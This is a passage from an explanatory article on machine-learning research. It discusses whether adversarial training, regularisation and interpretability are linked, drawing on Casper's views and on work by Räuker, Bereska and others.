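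If regularisation is the common cause, a developer can choose the kind that most improves the property they need. The sensitivity penalty of Moshe and colleagues suggests that this may not be adversarial training when the goal is interpretability. Robustness and interpretability also have different requirements. A defender has to worry about the worst perturbation, since one successful attack is enough to cause harm, while an inspector can learn a lot from a gradient that is informative for most inputs.

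Räuker and colleagues also describe close links between interpretability and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones), modularity and network compression. For example, a compressed network has fewer unimportant neurons for people to waste time studying. By the standard that makes interpretability and robustness one problem, these areas would be part of it too. Casper is comfortable with that broader picture, but it gives a developer no particular reason to start with adversarial training.

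Robustness and internal measures of interpretability don't always improve together either. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could increase the number of effective features in networks with spare capacity, so a robust network may have more features to interpret. Researchers have also made progress on standard models, as in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the auditors interpreted only part of the model but found features they could act on.

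Casper told Filan that it is easy to regularise a network until it is useless. He hoped developers could find a middle ground, perhaps by combining adversarial training with sparse or modular architectures, and was surprised at how little research there was on such combinations. Filan raised the common objection that deep networks may perform so well because they find their own structure, so imposing structure to make them interpretable would hurt their performance. Casper expected this to be true to some extent, but thought some methods would give more interpretability than others for the same loss of performance.

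By his 2025 talk, Casper was emphasizing attacks more for testing models than for training them. This keeps the part of his argument that attacks are useful for inspecting models, and such testing works on standard models.
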